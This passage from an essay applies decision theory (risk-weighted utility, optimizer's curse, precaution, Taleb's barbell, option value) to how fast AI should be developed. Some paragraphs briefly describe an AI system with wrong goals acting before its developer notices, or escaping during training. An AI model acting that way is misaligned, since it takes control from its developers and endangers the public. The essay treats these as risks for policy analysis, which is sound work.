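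Critics reply that such people can end up worse off for certain. Suppose Sheila later has to choose between another sure 49 species and a reserve where she will see 100 if the migration *has* started. Playing safe both times gets her 98 species, when gambling both times would have guaranteed her 100. Pettigrew answers that if she knows about both choices in advance, she can plan for them together and take the 100. If she doesn't know, her loss is no stranger than the losses expected utility maximizers can suffer when new evidence changes their minds between two bets. This defence seems fair, but it means that the right amount of caution in one decision depends on which others are coming.

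### When survival is the gamble

Risk aversion seems to favour preventing extinction, as long as extinction is the worst that can happen. Pettigrew asks what follows if it isn't. He considers four futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily good life:

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million |
| Middling | 10¹³ | nearly all the rest |
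| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion |

A donor can support either a Happy Future Fund, which makes extinction slightly less likely, or a Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity. A donation to the Happy Future Fund raises the chance of a long, happy future by three in ten billion. It also raises the chance of a long, miserable future by one in ten billion, because the effort may lengthen the future without making it happy.

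By expected value, the Happy Future Fund gains 3 billion units from the happy future and loses 1 billion from the miserable one. With the risk function r(p) = p², the gain shrinks to about 6,000 units, because squaring a one-in-a-million chance almost eliminates it, while the loss grows to 2 billion. Pettigrew finds that for any risk function pⁿ with n above 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation ranks first and the Happy Future Fund last. He also argues that even people who like risk should choose this way, because morality requires them to consider the risk attitudes of everyone they affect and give extra weight to the cautious. He says this isn't a definitive argument for extinction, and many readers will take it as a refutation of the premises.

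The result depends heavily on how the Quiet End Foundation shifts the probabilities. Pettigrew assumes it takes the same amount of probability from each of the three futures in which humanity survives. That cuts the chance of the miserable future by a fifth but the chance of the happy one by only one part in 5,000. A quiet end would more naturally reduce all three by the same proportion. In that case, with r(p) = p², the loss of middling futures counts about a thousand times as much as the misery avoided, and the cautious donor should keep the money.

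Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, make a more practical objection. Someone who fears a long miserable future can work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to replace a given chance of misery with the same chance of a good future than with the same chance of extinction. They add that humanity is unlikely to go extinct voluntarily, so hastening extinction could make terrible outcomes more likely.

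They also doubt that people should adopt the risk attitudes of others. Pettigrew's main example is a mountaineer roped to seven companions, some of whom would rather turn back than risk serious injury. Most people think she should turn back, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain this by a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. With future people, the choice itself can determine which risk attitudes exist. For example, a couple might have a timid child with uncertain prospects if they have one early, or a bold child with a secure but unexciting life if they wait. Each child's attitude to risk would favour having had the other child.

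Mogensen identifies a further problem, which concerns future people. A planner who respects everyone's attitude to risk should assess how good each gamble is for each person by that person's own standards, then combine the results. But people who will exist only if humanity survives have no level of welfare if it doesn't, so the planner can't do the calculation for them. Pettigrew avoids this problem by applying a single risk function to total welfare, but that doesn't seem to be what respect for individuals requires.

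### Bad outcomes and wasted efforts

Donors often call themselves risk-averse when they prefer a proven health charity to work on extinction risk that will almost certainly achieve nothing. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the desire to make a difference* that these donors are averse to the risk of their own contribution being wasted. Buchak's rule instead concerns how well the world goes, and aversion to bad outcomes for the world often strengthens the case for preventing extinction. In the running example, the rule with r(p) = p² counts a fall in the chance of extinction from 10% to 5% as 9.25 points instead of 5.

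Greaves and colleagues argue that aversion to making no difference conflicts with benevolence. A version of their example uses a fair coin:

| Value of the world | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Option A adds 10 whichever way the coin lands. Option B adds 0 or 21, so a donor who dislikes uncertainty about their own contribution may choose A. But the world's total is equally likely to be 10 or 20 under A, and equally likely to be 10 or 21 under B, so nobody who cares only about the world could prefer A.

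The same attitude can lead a group to do less good. Suppose two donors can each save two lives for certain, while causing a small harm equivalent to a tenth of a life. Each could instead back a risky project that saves four lives or none, and exactly one of the two projects will work. If both play safe, the net benefit is equivalent to saving 3.8 lives. If both take the risk, they save four lives for certain. Funders of AI safety would be in this position if they had to choose between modest, reliable projects and two rival methods, one of which was bound to succeed. Greaves and colleagues claim only that wanting to make a difference isn't purely a concern for others in such cases, not that it is always wrong.

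### How far apart are the estimates?

All these rules take the probabilities as given, but experts on AI disagree about them by large factors. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Structured debate hardly narrowed the gap. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who recently put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Harford suspects that people just make such numbers up.

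Track records don't settle whose probabilities to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The experts did better on AI progress, giving an average probability of 24.6% to developments that then happened, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. This is some reason to listen to the experts about AI, although people who forecast AI's abilities well may not be as good at forecasting whether it will kill people.

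Surveying more people wouldn't remove the uncertainty either. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. There is more agreement on some broader questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found that in mid-2026, both experts and superforecasters thought AI was more likely than not to cause a major harmful event by 2050. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported another recent survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

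Suppose that fast development doubles the risk of extinction and adds one percentage point to the chance of the best outcome. With L at 0, fast development is worth choosing only if K is above about 14 if the superforecasters' figure is right, 40 if the experts' is right and 110 if the risk is 10%. An expected value maximizer who gives the three figures equal weight should use their average, about 4.5%, and require a K of about 55. The disagreement between the figures has no further effect on that person's decision.

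### The optimizer's curse

K is even harder to estimate, and choosing between strategies makes the errors worse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value will usually turn out worse than its estimate, even if no individual estimate is biased. This is because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value has been overestimated. The forum post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook illustration in which every option is worth 0 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate is about 0.85 with three options and about 2 with 30.

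The curse also favours poorly understood options. The blogger titotal simulated 30 charities in *The best cause will disappoint you*. Half were speculative, meaning that their estimates had errors four times as large as the rest, but they were no better on average. The charity with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time and was usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored the speculative charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate.

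Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have expected before doing the analysis. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, then:

corrected value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

Suppose an analyst estimates K at 100, but similar technologies suggest a value of about 15 with a spread of 10. With L at 0, fast development has the higher expected value when K is above 20, so the size of the error decides the matter:

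| Spread of errors | α | Corrected K | Better pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 57.5 | Fast |
| 30 | 0.10 | 23.5 | Fast |
| 50 | 0.04 | 18.3 | Slow |

When K is huge, it makes more sense to apply the formula to powers of ten. Suppose the prior centres on 100 and may be off by one power of ten, while an estimate of 1,000,000 may be off by two. Then α is 0.2, and the central value rises only from 100 to about 630. The average is higher, about 5,300, because K could still be far above its central value, but even the average is less than a hundredth of the estimate.

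The correction is only as good as the prior, and the spread of true values is a guess because nobody has seen a range of AI futures and measured their values. In the last row of the table, doubling that spread to 20 would raise the corrected K to about 27 and make fast development better again. As titotal notes, the curse is weaker when the true values have a heavy tail and stronger when the errors do. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* raises the possibility that an extreme estimate is also a sign that the method behind it is unreliable.

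The same formula applies to L. Suppose the estimates are 100 for K and 60 for L, and the priors are 15 and 0. The unadjusted difference of 40 favours fast development. If α is 0.5 for both, the difference shrinks to 27.5 and fast development is still better. But if L is better understood and has an α of 0.8, its estimate shrinks only to 48, which reduces the difference to 9.5 and makes slow development better.

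So distrust of large numbers favours caution only if the bad outcome is easier to estimate than the good one. That is plausible for extinction, whose value is 0 by definition on this scale, though its probability is uncertain. It is much less plausible for futures of vast suffering, which are as speculative as utopias. How people arrived at the numbers also matters. Someone who compared many strategies and recommends the best has probably overestimated its K and underestimated its L. Someone who searched many possible disasters for the worst has probably overestimated L.

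### Deciding without probabilities

If the probabilities are this unreliable, a decision maker might prefer a rule that doesn't need them, such as maximin, which selects the option with the best worst outcome. Buchak's formula reduces to maximin when r(p) is 0 for every probability below 1, because then only the guaranteed minimum counts. In the running example, both paces can end in the same catastrophe, so maximin would rank them equally even if the chance of catastrophe were 90% at one pace and 1% at the other.

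Another version of maximin applies to the probabilities instead of the outcomes. The decision maker lists the estimates that seem credible, calculates each option's expected value under the estimate least favourable to it, and chooses the option with the highest result. With the three estimates of extinction risk above, the decision maker uses the 10% figure, so fast development needs a K above 110 instead of 55. This rule can distinguish between the two paces of development, but it gives great influence to whoever makes the most pessimistic credible forecast.

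Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. Suppose fast development gains K if AI is safe and loses L if it is dangerous, while slow development gives 10 either way. The most that a fast developer can regret is 10 + L, and the most that a slow developer can regret is K − 10. Fast development is therefore better if K exceeds L by more than 20, which is also the expected-value threshold in the running example. The two rules agree because fast development in that example adds equally to both extremes. If danger were 20 times as likely as safety, the expected-value threshold for K would be much higher, but the minimax regret threshold would be the same.

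Adding a policy that the rule rejects can also change which policy wins. If K is 25 and L is 0, the largest regret is 10 for fast development and 15 for slow, so fast development wins. Adding a third policy, worth 20 if AI is dangerous and nothing if it is safe, raises the largest regret for fast development to 20. The largest regret for slow development stays at 15, and the new policy's is 25, so slow development now wins.

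The strong precautionary principle prohibits any action that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. Buchak reaches a similar conclusion about climate policy, because she thinks people should be very risk-avoidant by default when they choose for future generations. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that the strong principle forbids every option, since inaction has dangers too. Delaying AI, for example, has its own dangers.

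Sunstein is more sympathetic to a narrow principle for catastrophes, which would allow people to guard against the worst case when they can't assign probabilities, one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, and avoiding it means giving up little. A choice between fast and slow development may fail the last two conditions, because slow development can also end in extinction and, if K is large, giving up part of the chance of the best outcome isn't a small loss. The principle better fits precautions that sacrifice less, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release.

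## When does a heavy upside tail justify bold bets?

A wider spread of outcomes raises the average result of some bets, although the cautious rules in the previous section penalize it. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, thinks such bets explain most technological progress. But in *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)* (2012), he points out that errors also make planes crash and buildings collapse. He thinks trial and error works only where mistakes do little harm and successes bring large gains.

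### Jensen's inequality

Taleb's argument rests on a result that the mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906. If a payoff f is convex, then for any uncertain quantity x:

average of f(x) ≥ f(average of x)

In an example from Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Antifragile*, oil costs $10 and a buyer pays $1 for an option to buy it at $10 next year. If the price stays at $10, the option is worthless. If the price is equally likely to go to $8 or $12, the option pays $1 on average, which just covers its cost. If it is equally likely to go to $5 or $15, the option pays $2.50 on average, for a profit of $1.50. The average price of oil is $10 in every case, so the profit comes from the spread in prices. Taleb uses "convexity bias" for the difference between the option's average payoff and its payoff at the average price.

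Experimenters who can throw away their failures hold a similar option. A cook adds a spice to hummus, tastes it, and keeps the new recipe only if it is better. In the 1920s, researchers such as Gerhard Domagk tested hundreds of dyes with little understanding of the biology, and this work led to the first antimicrobial drugs. Taleb thinks that one trial in a thousand can bring half the total gain, and that nobody knows beforehand which one. So he recommends making each trial cheap and dividing the money equally among as many as possible.

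Critics have compared this advice to buying lottery tickets. Taleb replies that lotteries are overpriced and have a known top prize, while research has no known upper limit. Even without a limit, someone still has to judge whether the trials will return more than they cost, and people who pick the projects with the highest estimates will tend to pick ones they have overestimated, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.

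A payoff can also be convex over one range and concave over another. Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, apply a simple test to doses of medicine. If f(x) is the benefit of a dose x, they compare a steady dose with one that alternates between a little more and a little less:

(f(x + λ) + f(x − λ))/2 − f(x)

If the result is positive, alternating between 120% and 80% of the usual dose works better than giving 100% every time. Most responses to medicine follow an S-shaped curve, which is convex at the bottom and concave at the top, so alternating can help when the usual dose is low and do harm when it is high.

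The same test applies to the choice of pace in the running example. The average of the two extremes minus the ordinary outcome is (K − L)/2 − 10, which is positive exactly when fast development has the higher expected value. Calling AI a convex bet is therefore a claim about K and L and can't serve as a separate argument for speed.

Small experiments can also mislead about how a payoff behaves at larger scales. Suppose a laboratory can discard any result down to −100 without loss, but anything worse escapes and causes a loss of 1,000. If its results are equally likely to be +10 or −10, it gains 5 on average. If they are equally likely to be +200 or −200, it gains 200 or loses 1,000, an average loss of 400. Taleb calls things that gain from disorder "antifragile", and he and West require them to have both a convex payoff and a limit on the worst losses.

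### The barbell

An investor can impose that limit with a barbell, which combines very safe holdings with small, high-variance bets and avoids medium-risk assets. Suppose someone with 100 keeps 90 in safe bonds and divides the other 10 among ten bets. Each bet costs 1 and has a 2% chance of paying 100, so it gains 1 on average. Ignoring interest, the investor can't lose more than 10, has an 18% chance of at least one win, and ends up with 110 on average. Someone who puts all 100 into medium-risk assets needs to judge their risks correctly, because an unexpected crash could cost far more than 10.

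Geman, Geman and Taleb (2014), in *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy*, derive the barbell for investors who have to limit their worst losses but know little else about how their investments will behave. They look for the distribution of returns with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that assumes as little as possible beyond what the investors know. That distribution is shaped like a barbell, with as much certainty as possible on one side and as much uncertainty as possible on the other.

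The cap on losses has to be real. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, compare a portfolio that is 80% safe to an insured house, but note that this assumes the insurer is not itself a risk. Limited liability also caps losses, but only for those making the bet. Shareholders in an AI company can lose no more than they invested, while a disaster could cost everyone else far more. The shareholders' payoff is then convex because the public bears the losses beyond the cap.

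Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the US government to have insurers estimate the cost of the most severe AI risks, as it has long done for hypothetical terrorist attacks. Such estimates could show what the public stands to lose from a bold bet on AI, although no insurer could pay claims after human extinction.

### Hits-based giving

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky applied similar reasoning to charity in a post for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. He considered a grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths at least as good as one that would certainly prevent 500, and he was willing to fund projects that were more than 90% likely to fail. He suspected that philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. His examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farming research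 behind the Green Revolution, which some people credit with saving over a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill.

Karnofsky argued that such a funder should not insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, because an idea that has both has probably already found other backers. He admitted that his examples might suffer from survivorship bias, since nobody had counted the failures behind each success. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, published later that year, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 to anyone who would study the question.

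A large portfolio makes at least one success more likely if the projects are roughly independent. A hundred of the bets described above will all fail about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). If they all depended on the same scientific idea, they could all fail 98% of the time. The average gain would be the same either way, so independence matters most to funders who need at least one success or would run out of money without one.

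### The other heavy tail

Karnofsky chose his historical examples for the size of their effects and noted that he was not judging whether those effects were good, so a hit could also be harmful. If each bet also has a 0.1% chance of losing 2,000, the average falls by 2, turning a gain of 1 into a loss of 1. Yet about 90% of hundred-bet portfolios would avoid the disaster (0.999¹⁰⁰) and roughly double their money. A funder would have to watch about 3,000 bets to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

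Making more of these bets would only add to the expected loss. Either capping each loss at 500 or stopping three quarters of the disasters in time would bring the average back to a gain of 0.5.

In Walker's interview *Meditations on Extremistan*, Taleb explains that when rare events are missing from the data, past results can mislead people in either direction. In biotechnology the rare events are mostly successes, so the average of past results is usually too low. In banking and insurance the rare events are mostly disasters, so the average is usually too high. People need to know which case they are in before using a good track record as evidence for a bold strategy, and they may not be able to tell from the record itself.

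Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, argue that charity may have both kinds of rare event. Effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, often say that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. Kokotajlo and Oprea think that each of the usual reasons for believing in this heavy right tail also supports a heavy left tail, in which the worst projects do orders of magnitude more harm than merely ineffective ones:

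- History has examples of enormous good, but also of well-meant schemes that did enormous harm. Taleb mentions Mao's campaign to kill sparrows, which let insects multiply and contributed to a famine.
- Charity has no efficient market. Excellent projects can go without money because no investor profits from finding them, and harmful ones can keep their funding because no customer leaves.
- The effect of a project is often the product of many factors, such as how many people it reaches, for how long, and how much it changes for each of them. Multiplying many independent factors tends to give a heavy tail. If the change is for the worse, the same reach and duration multiply the harm.

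They also argue that a person who takes on an important project may crowd out someone more competent who would otherwise have done it. If the project then fails, the world loses as much as a success would have brought.

A whole class of projects can therefore be harmful on average even if nearly every example is good, as in the hundred-bet portfolios. So Kokotajlo and Oprea reject MacAskill's earlier suggestion that the value of a class is roughly the value of its best member. They also point out that stopping someone else's disastrous project can be one of the best things a person can do.

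A typical charity probably has a lighter left tail than right tail, because people choose projects they expect to help and usually stop when they notice serious harm. This reasoning is weaker when the harm is invisible at first or impossible to undo. Karnofsky advised considering both the best and the worst plausible outcomes of a grant, and being more cautious if the worst could do great damage.

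### Ruin

A funder who loses 2,000 can make up for it later if there is money left. Ruin is a loss that prevents any further bets. Suppose a gamble has a 5% chance of ruin and otherwise increases a player's wealth by 10%. If 100 people each play once, about 95 end up richer, but one person who plays 100 times in a row has only a 0.6% chance of avoiding ruin. That player's expected wealth still grows by 4.5% a round, reaching about 82 times its starting level, but nearly all of that average comes from the 0.6% chance of avoiding ruin.

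Taleb, Read and colleagues base a rule for public policy on this idea in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). A society that takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin once will almost certainly survive. If it takes such a risk 10,000 times, its chance of ruin is 63%, and after 50,000 times the chance is over 99%. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable, and that anyone who proposes a risky action should have to show that it is safe.

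Taleb and colleagues propose a narrower rule than the strong precautionary principle that Sunstein criticizes. Their rule applies only when harm could spread through a whole system and a single event could outweigh all the others. They exclude small-scale nuclear power because the damage from a reactor accident is mostly local and well studied, but include genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably and interbreed with wild plants. They also argue that people who distrust scientific models should be more cautious, since greater uncertainty makes the worst outcomes more likely.

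Repeated risks do not always add up to certain ruin, however. If the first in a series of AI systems carried a 1% risk of extinction and each later system carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would never reach 2%. So the argument depends on whether safety measures improve faster than the systems become more dangerous.

Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm of ruin as infinite, so that no finite benefit can balance it. This creates the same difficulty as Weitzman's infinite loss. A planner could instead maximize the chance of survival, but that doesn't always mean avoiding new risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity faces a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, and that developing AI brings a one-time 5% risk but then halves the annual risk. The chance of surviving to a given date is lower with AI for about the first hundred years and higher after that.

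People can also disagree about which risks the rule covers. Walker objected that people can tell a story in which almost any risk spreads through a whole system. Taleb answered that people should use the rule mainly to identify where precaution is unnecessary. That works for reactors, but it helps less with a new technology whose failures nobody has yet seen.

### The Kelly criterion

A bet with a positive expected value can still ruin a gambler who stakes too much on it. Suppose a bet has a 55% chance of doubling the stake and a 45% chance of losing it. Someone who stakes everything each time multiplies their expected wealth by 1.1 a round, but has only a 0.25% chance of having any money left after ten rounds. Gamblers can avoid ruin by using the Kelly criterion, which sets the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run by maximizing the average logarithm of wealth. For an even-money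 bet like this one, the best stake as a share of wealth is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, or 10%. Wealth then grows by about 0.5% a round over a long series. With a stake of 20% it hardly grows, and with larger stakes it shrinks.

Kelly's rule suits an investor who makes many bets and can choose the size of each. Humanity can't choose to risk only a tenth of itself on a technology that might cause extinction. It also doesn't get a long series of such gambles with known odds, so the long-run growth rate that justifies the rule has little meaning here.

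Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a Kelly bettor refuses any chance of total loss, however large the prize. Jones's planner also has log utility but accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, because Jones sets the utility of death at zero. They disagree because they make different assumptions about how bad ruin is, and those assumptions can't be derived from the mathematics of long-run growth.

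Taleb told Walker that his concern is survival, and that the Kelly criterion is only one way to show why people should look at an activity as a whole rather than at a single bet. This part of the idea applies to AI, since the small risks of successive models add up.

### Which AI activities qualify?

Bold bets are safest when losses are capped, the bets are many and roughly independent, and people can stop the ones that go wrong. Medical uses of AI often meet all three conditions. A model can generate thousands of drug candidates, most of which fail in a test tube, and a trial that harms its volunteers can end before anyone else takes the drug. A patient's response is limited in both directions, as Taleb and West note of most medical payoffs, but a successful drug can help millions.

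There are exceptions, such as a single diagnostic model used by every hospital, where one hidden fault would affect patients everywhere. Taleb and colleagues make a similar point about planting a single crop over large areas, which left Ireland open to famine when disease struck its potatoes. A model that helps design viruses fails the test more seriously, because the worst of them could spread from person to person and nobody could recall it.

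Safety research also looks well suited to hits-based funding. Projects are cheap compared with training a leading model, researchers can try very different approaches, and most failures waste only time and money. But some safety research may have a heavy downside tail. A method that makes AI easier to control also makes it more useful, so it can attract investment and speed up the development of dangerous systems. A flawed safety test could persuade developers to release a model they would otherwise have held back. Neither harm would show up as a failed project, and nobody can withdraw a published method from circulation. Funders could reduce these dangers by asking, for each proposal, what would happen if it worked but was used badly, or if it was wrong and everyone trusted it.

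Frontier training runs, which produce the most capable new models, meet the conditions for bold bets least well. There are few of them, they rely on similar methods, and the losses from an AI takeover would have no cap. An ordinary failed run wastes money, and the developer can delete the result. But deletion helps only if the developer finds the problem before the system does serious harm. The most dangerous run would probably be one that succeeded in producing a very capable system, and the developer might learn that its goals were wrong only after it had acted on them. Small experiments that improve the design of a large run can be convex even if the large run isn't.

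Taleb told Walker that he did not think AI called for precaution. He said that people can shut down a computer, that robots could not climb stairs, and that AI was still many steps from becoming autonomous. He would restrict the use of dangerous technologies but not research on them. If AI learned to automate AI research, he said, people should worry then and impose constraints.

AI systems now do a growing share of that research, so his condition is already partly met. His answer is also hard to reconcile with the paper on precaution, which warns that evidence of ruin arrives too late to act on. Research and use are easy to tell apart when a modified plant stays in a greenhouse, but harder when an AI system writes code and runs experiments inside the company still developing it.

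### A barbell for AI policy

A strict barbell strategy would encourage people to experiment widely with AI applications whose failures stay small, while demanding very strong evidence of safety for the few projects that could cause ruin. In the nearest published proposal, *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) instead want governments to avoid heavy regulation now but build the capacity to act later. They argue that if AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good transition is worth doing. Bullock (2026) gives top priority to whistleblower protections, reporting requirements and transparency rules because they improve security without hindering innovation much.

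These measures resemble the small bets in a barbell, since each takes few resources and could prove extremely valuable. They don't provide the barbell's safe side, because information about a dangerous system limits the damage only if someone acts on it in time. A reader of the newsletter AI Frontiers similarly objected that preparing to respond "is not governance". The reader wanted systems built so that unauthorized actions are impossible, whether or not a person notices the problem. That would cap losses, but only if engineers could specify every dangerous action beforehand, which seems unlikely for a system more capable than they are.

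Amodei objected in June 2026, worried that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. The framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further than gathering information and would give government the authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. That authority could limit the harm from a released model, but not, by itself, from one that escaped during training or that its developer used internally to build a successor.

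The two ends of a barbell also affect each other, because the more people can gain from applications with limited risks, the less reason they have to gamble at the frontier. Suppose wider use of existing models raised the value of the ordinary outcome in the running example from 10 to 12 at either pace. K would then have to exceed L by more than 24, instead of 20, to justify fast development.

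## What is it worth to keep options open?

A barbell strategy limits how much people stake on a technology at once. They can also put off the decision until they know more, and the value of being able to do so is called option value. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s for decisions about land and roads.

### From forests to factories

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects whose environmental costs are uncertain, such as the development of wild land. People who preserve the land this year can still develop it next year, but development can't be undone. A planner who only compares today's estimates of the value of preservation and development will therefore develop too readily. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest, and similarly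 concluded that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are neutral about risk. This reason for caution therefore applies even to people who care only about expected value, whereas the risk-weighted rules discussed earlier do not.

Arrow and Fisher called the missing value quasi-option value. It is the extra value of preserving the land when people will learn more before their next decision. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes it as a kind of tax that planners should add to the cost of development if they ignore future information.

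Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied the same reasoning to business investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) gives the example of a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now has an expected gain of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it gives up the first year's sales but avoids having built the factory if the price falls. Its expected gain is then $386, so the flexibility to wait is worth $86.

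If the value of a project keeps fluctuating, a small profit is not enough to justify an irreversible investment. Suppose the interest rate is 4%, a project pays out 4% of its value each year, and that value typically moves by 20% a year. Pindyck's formulas imply that the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the value moves by 30% a year, the threshold rises to about 2.8 times the cost. Greater uncertainty makes the opportunity to invest more valuable, but it also gives the firm more reason to wait. When oil prices became harder to predict in the mid-1980s, for instance, oil companies paid more than ever for drilling rights but spent less on development.

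### Launch now or test first

Suppose a laboratory has a new AI system with an 80% chance of being safe. Launching it now yields 100 if it is safe and −200 if it isn't. The laboratory could instead test the system for a year, which would lower the gain from a safe launch to 90. Never launching yields 0.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 0.8 × 90 = 72 |
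| Wait for a test that misses half of unsafe systems | 0.8 × 90 − 0.1 × 200 = 52 |
| Wait, then launch whatever the test shows | 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 200 = 32 |

According to Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), an investor should commit now only if the loss from delay exceeds the probability that waiting would reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. Here the expected loss from delay is 8 (0.8 × 10). A test that catches a share *c* of unsafe systems avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × *c* × 200, or 40*c*. Waiting for the test is therefore better if it catches more than a fifth of unsafe systems.

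These figures assume that the test never fails a safe system. A test that catches half of unsafe systems is worth waiting for only if it wrongly fails fewer than one safe system in six.

There are two measures of option value, and they give different numbers here. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that they were equivalent, but later work showed that they are not. Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* that quasi-option value is what learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait. Waiting is worth 72 with a perfect test and 32 without learning, so the quasi-option value is 40. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is what the chance to wait and learn adds to a choice between launching now and never launching. Launching now is worth 40, so this option value is 72 − 40, or 32. A positive quasi-option value doesn't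 show that waiting is right. A test that catches a tenth of unsafe systems has a quasi-option value of 4, but waiting for it is worth only 36, less than launching now.

A heavy upside tail affects this choice only through the cost of delay. If waiting always costs 10, raising the gain from 100 to 1,000 doesn't change how good the test must be, because the laboratory can collect the extra 900 whether it waits or not. But if waiting costs a tenth of the gain, then with a gain of 1,000 it costs 80 on average, which is more than the 40 that even a perfect test would save. So someone who argues for launching now because the benefits are vast has to explain why a delay would forfeit a substantial share of them. A civilization that might last for millions of years would lose little by starting a year later, unless the delay also changed its chances of starting at all.

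As the potential loss grows, the share of unsafe systems the test must catch first falls and then rises. If the loss doubles from 200 to 400, the test needs to catch only a tenth of them, since each one it catches saves more. At a loss of 400, launching now is worth exactly 0. If the loss is any larger, never launching is better than launching untested, so the test has to catch enough unsafe systems to make launching better than never launching. If the loss is 2,000, it has to catch more than 82%. A weak test is therefore most useful when launching untested and never launching are close in value, and it can't justify launching a system that might do enormous damage.

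### When does waiting pay?

Waiting has informational value only if people learn something during the delay, so "we don't know enough" is a reason to delay only when someone can say what they expect to find out. Bernanke notes that uncertainty which nobody expects to shrink soon shouldn't affect the timing of an investment. If the laboratory spent the year polishing the system instead of testing it, it would learn nothing more about the system's safety, and waiting would be worth 32.

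Somebody also has to be able and willing to act on the results. Fisher points out that the option to postpone has value only because people expect to learn, and that the information has value only because they are still free to choose. Suppose a test catches half of unsafe systems, but the laboratory, under commercial pressure, heeds only 30% of the warnings. It stops 15% of the unsafe systems. Waiting is then worth 38, slightly less than launching at once. This is a reason for governments to build the capacity to act on warnings, as *Radical Optionality* proposes.

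Finally, the losses from delay can exceed the value of the information. In Pindyck's example, a firm that could build the factory for less than $642 should do so immediately, because the year of lost sales would outweigh the protection against a fall in price. It should also build immediately, at the original cost of $800, if the chance of a price rise is above 88%. A firm that waits may also lose the market to a competitor if there is room for only one firm. The forum post *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* makes a similar point about altruistic projects, where delay postpones the benefits and can also mean losing the opportunity. With a perfect test, a 10% chance of losing the opportunity reduces the value of waiting by as much as a guaranteed 10% fall in the gain.

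### Irreversible losses on both sides

Extinction is the clearest irreversible loss, but delaying AI can cause irreversible losses too. About 60 million people die each year, and if an AI system could have saved some of them, no later decision would bring them back. The OECD notes that both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be irreversible.

In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, Arrow and Fisher explain that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action but doesn't rule it out. People should still weigh the reduced benefits against the costs as usual. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, similarly describes precaution as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. In the launch example, the premium is 8. In Bostrom's surgery comparison, however, nobody can freeze the status quo for the patient.

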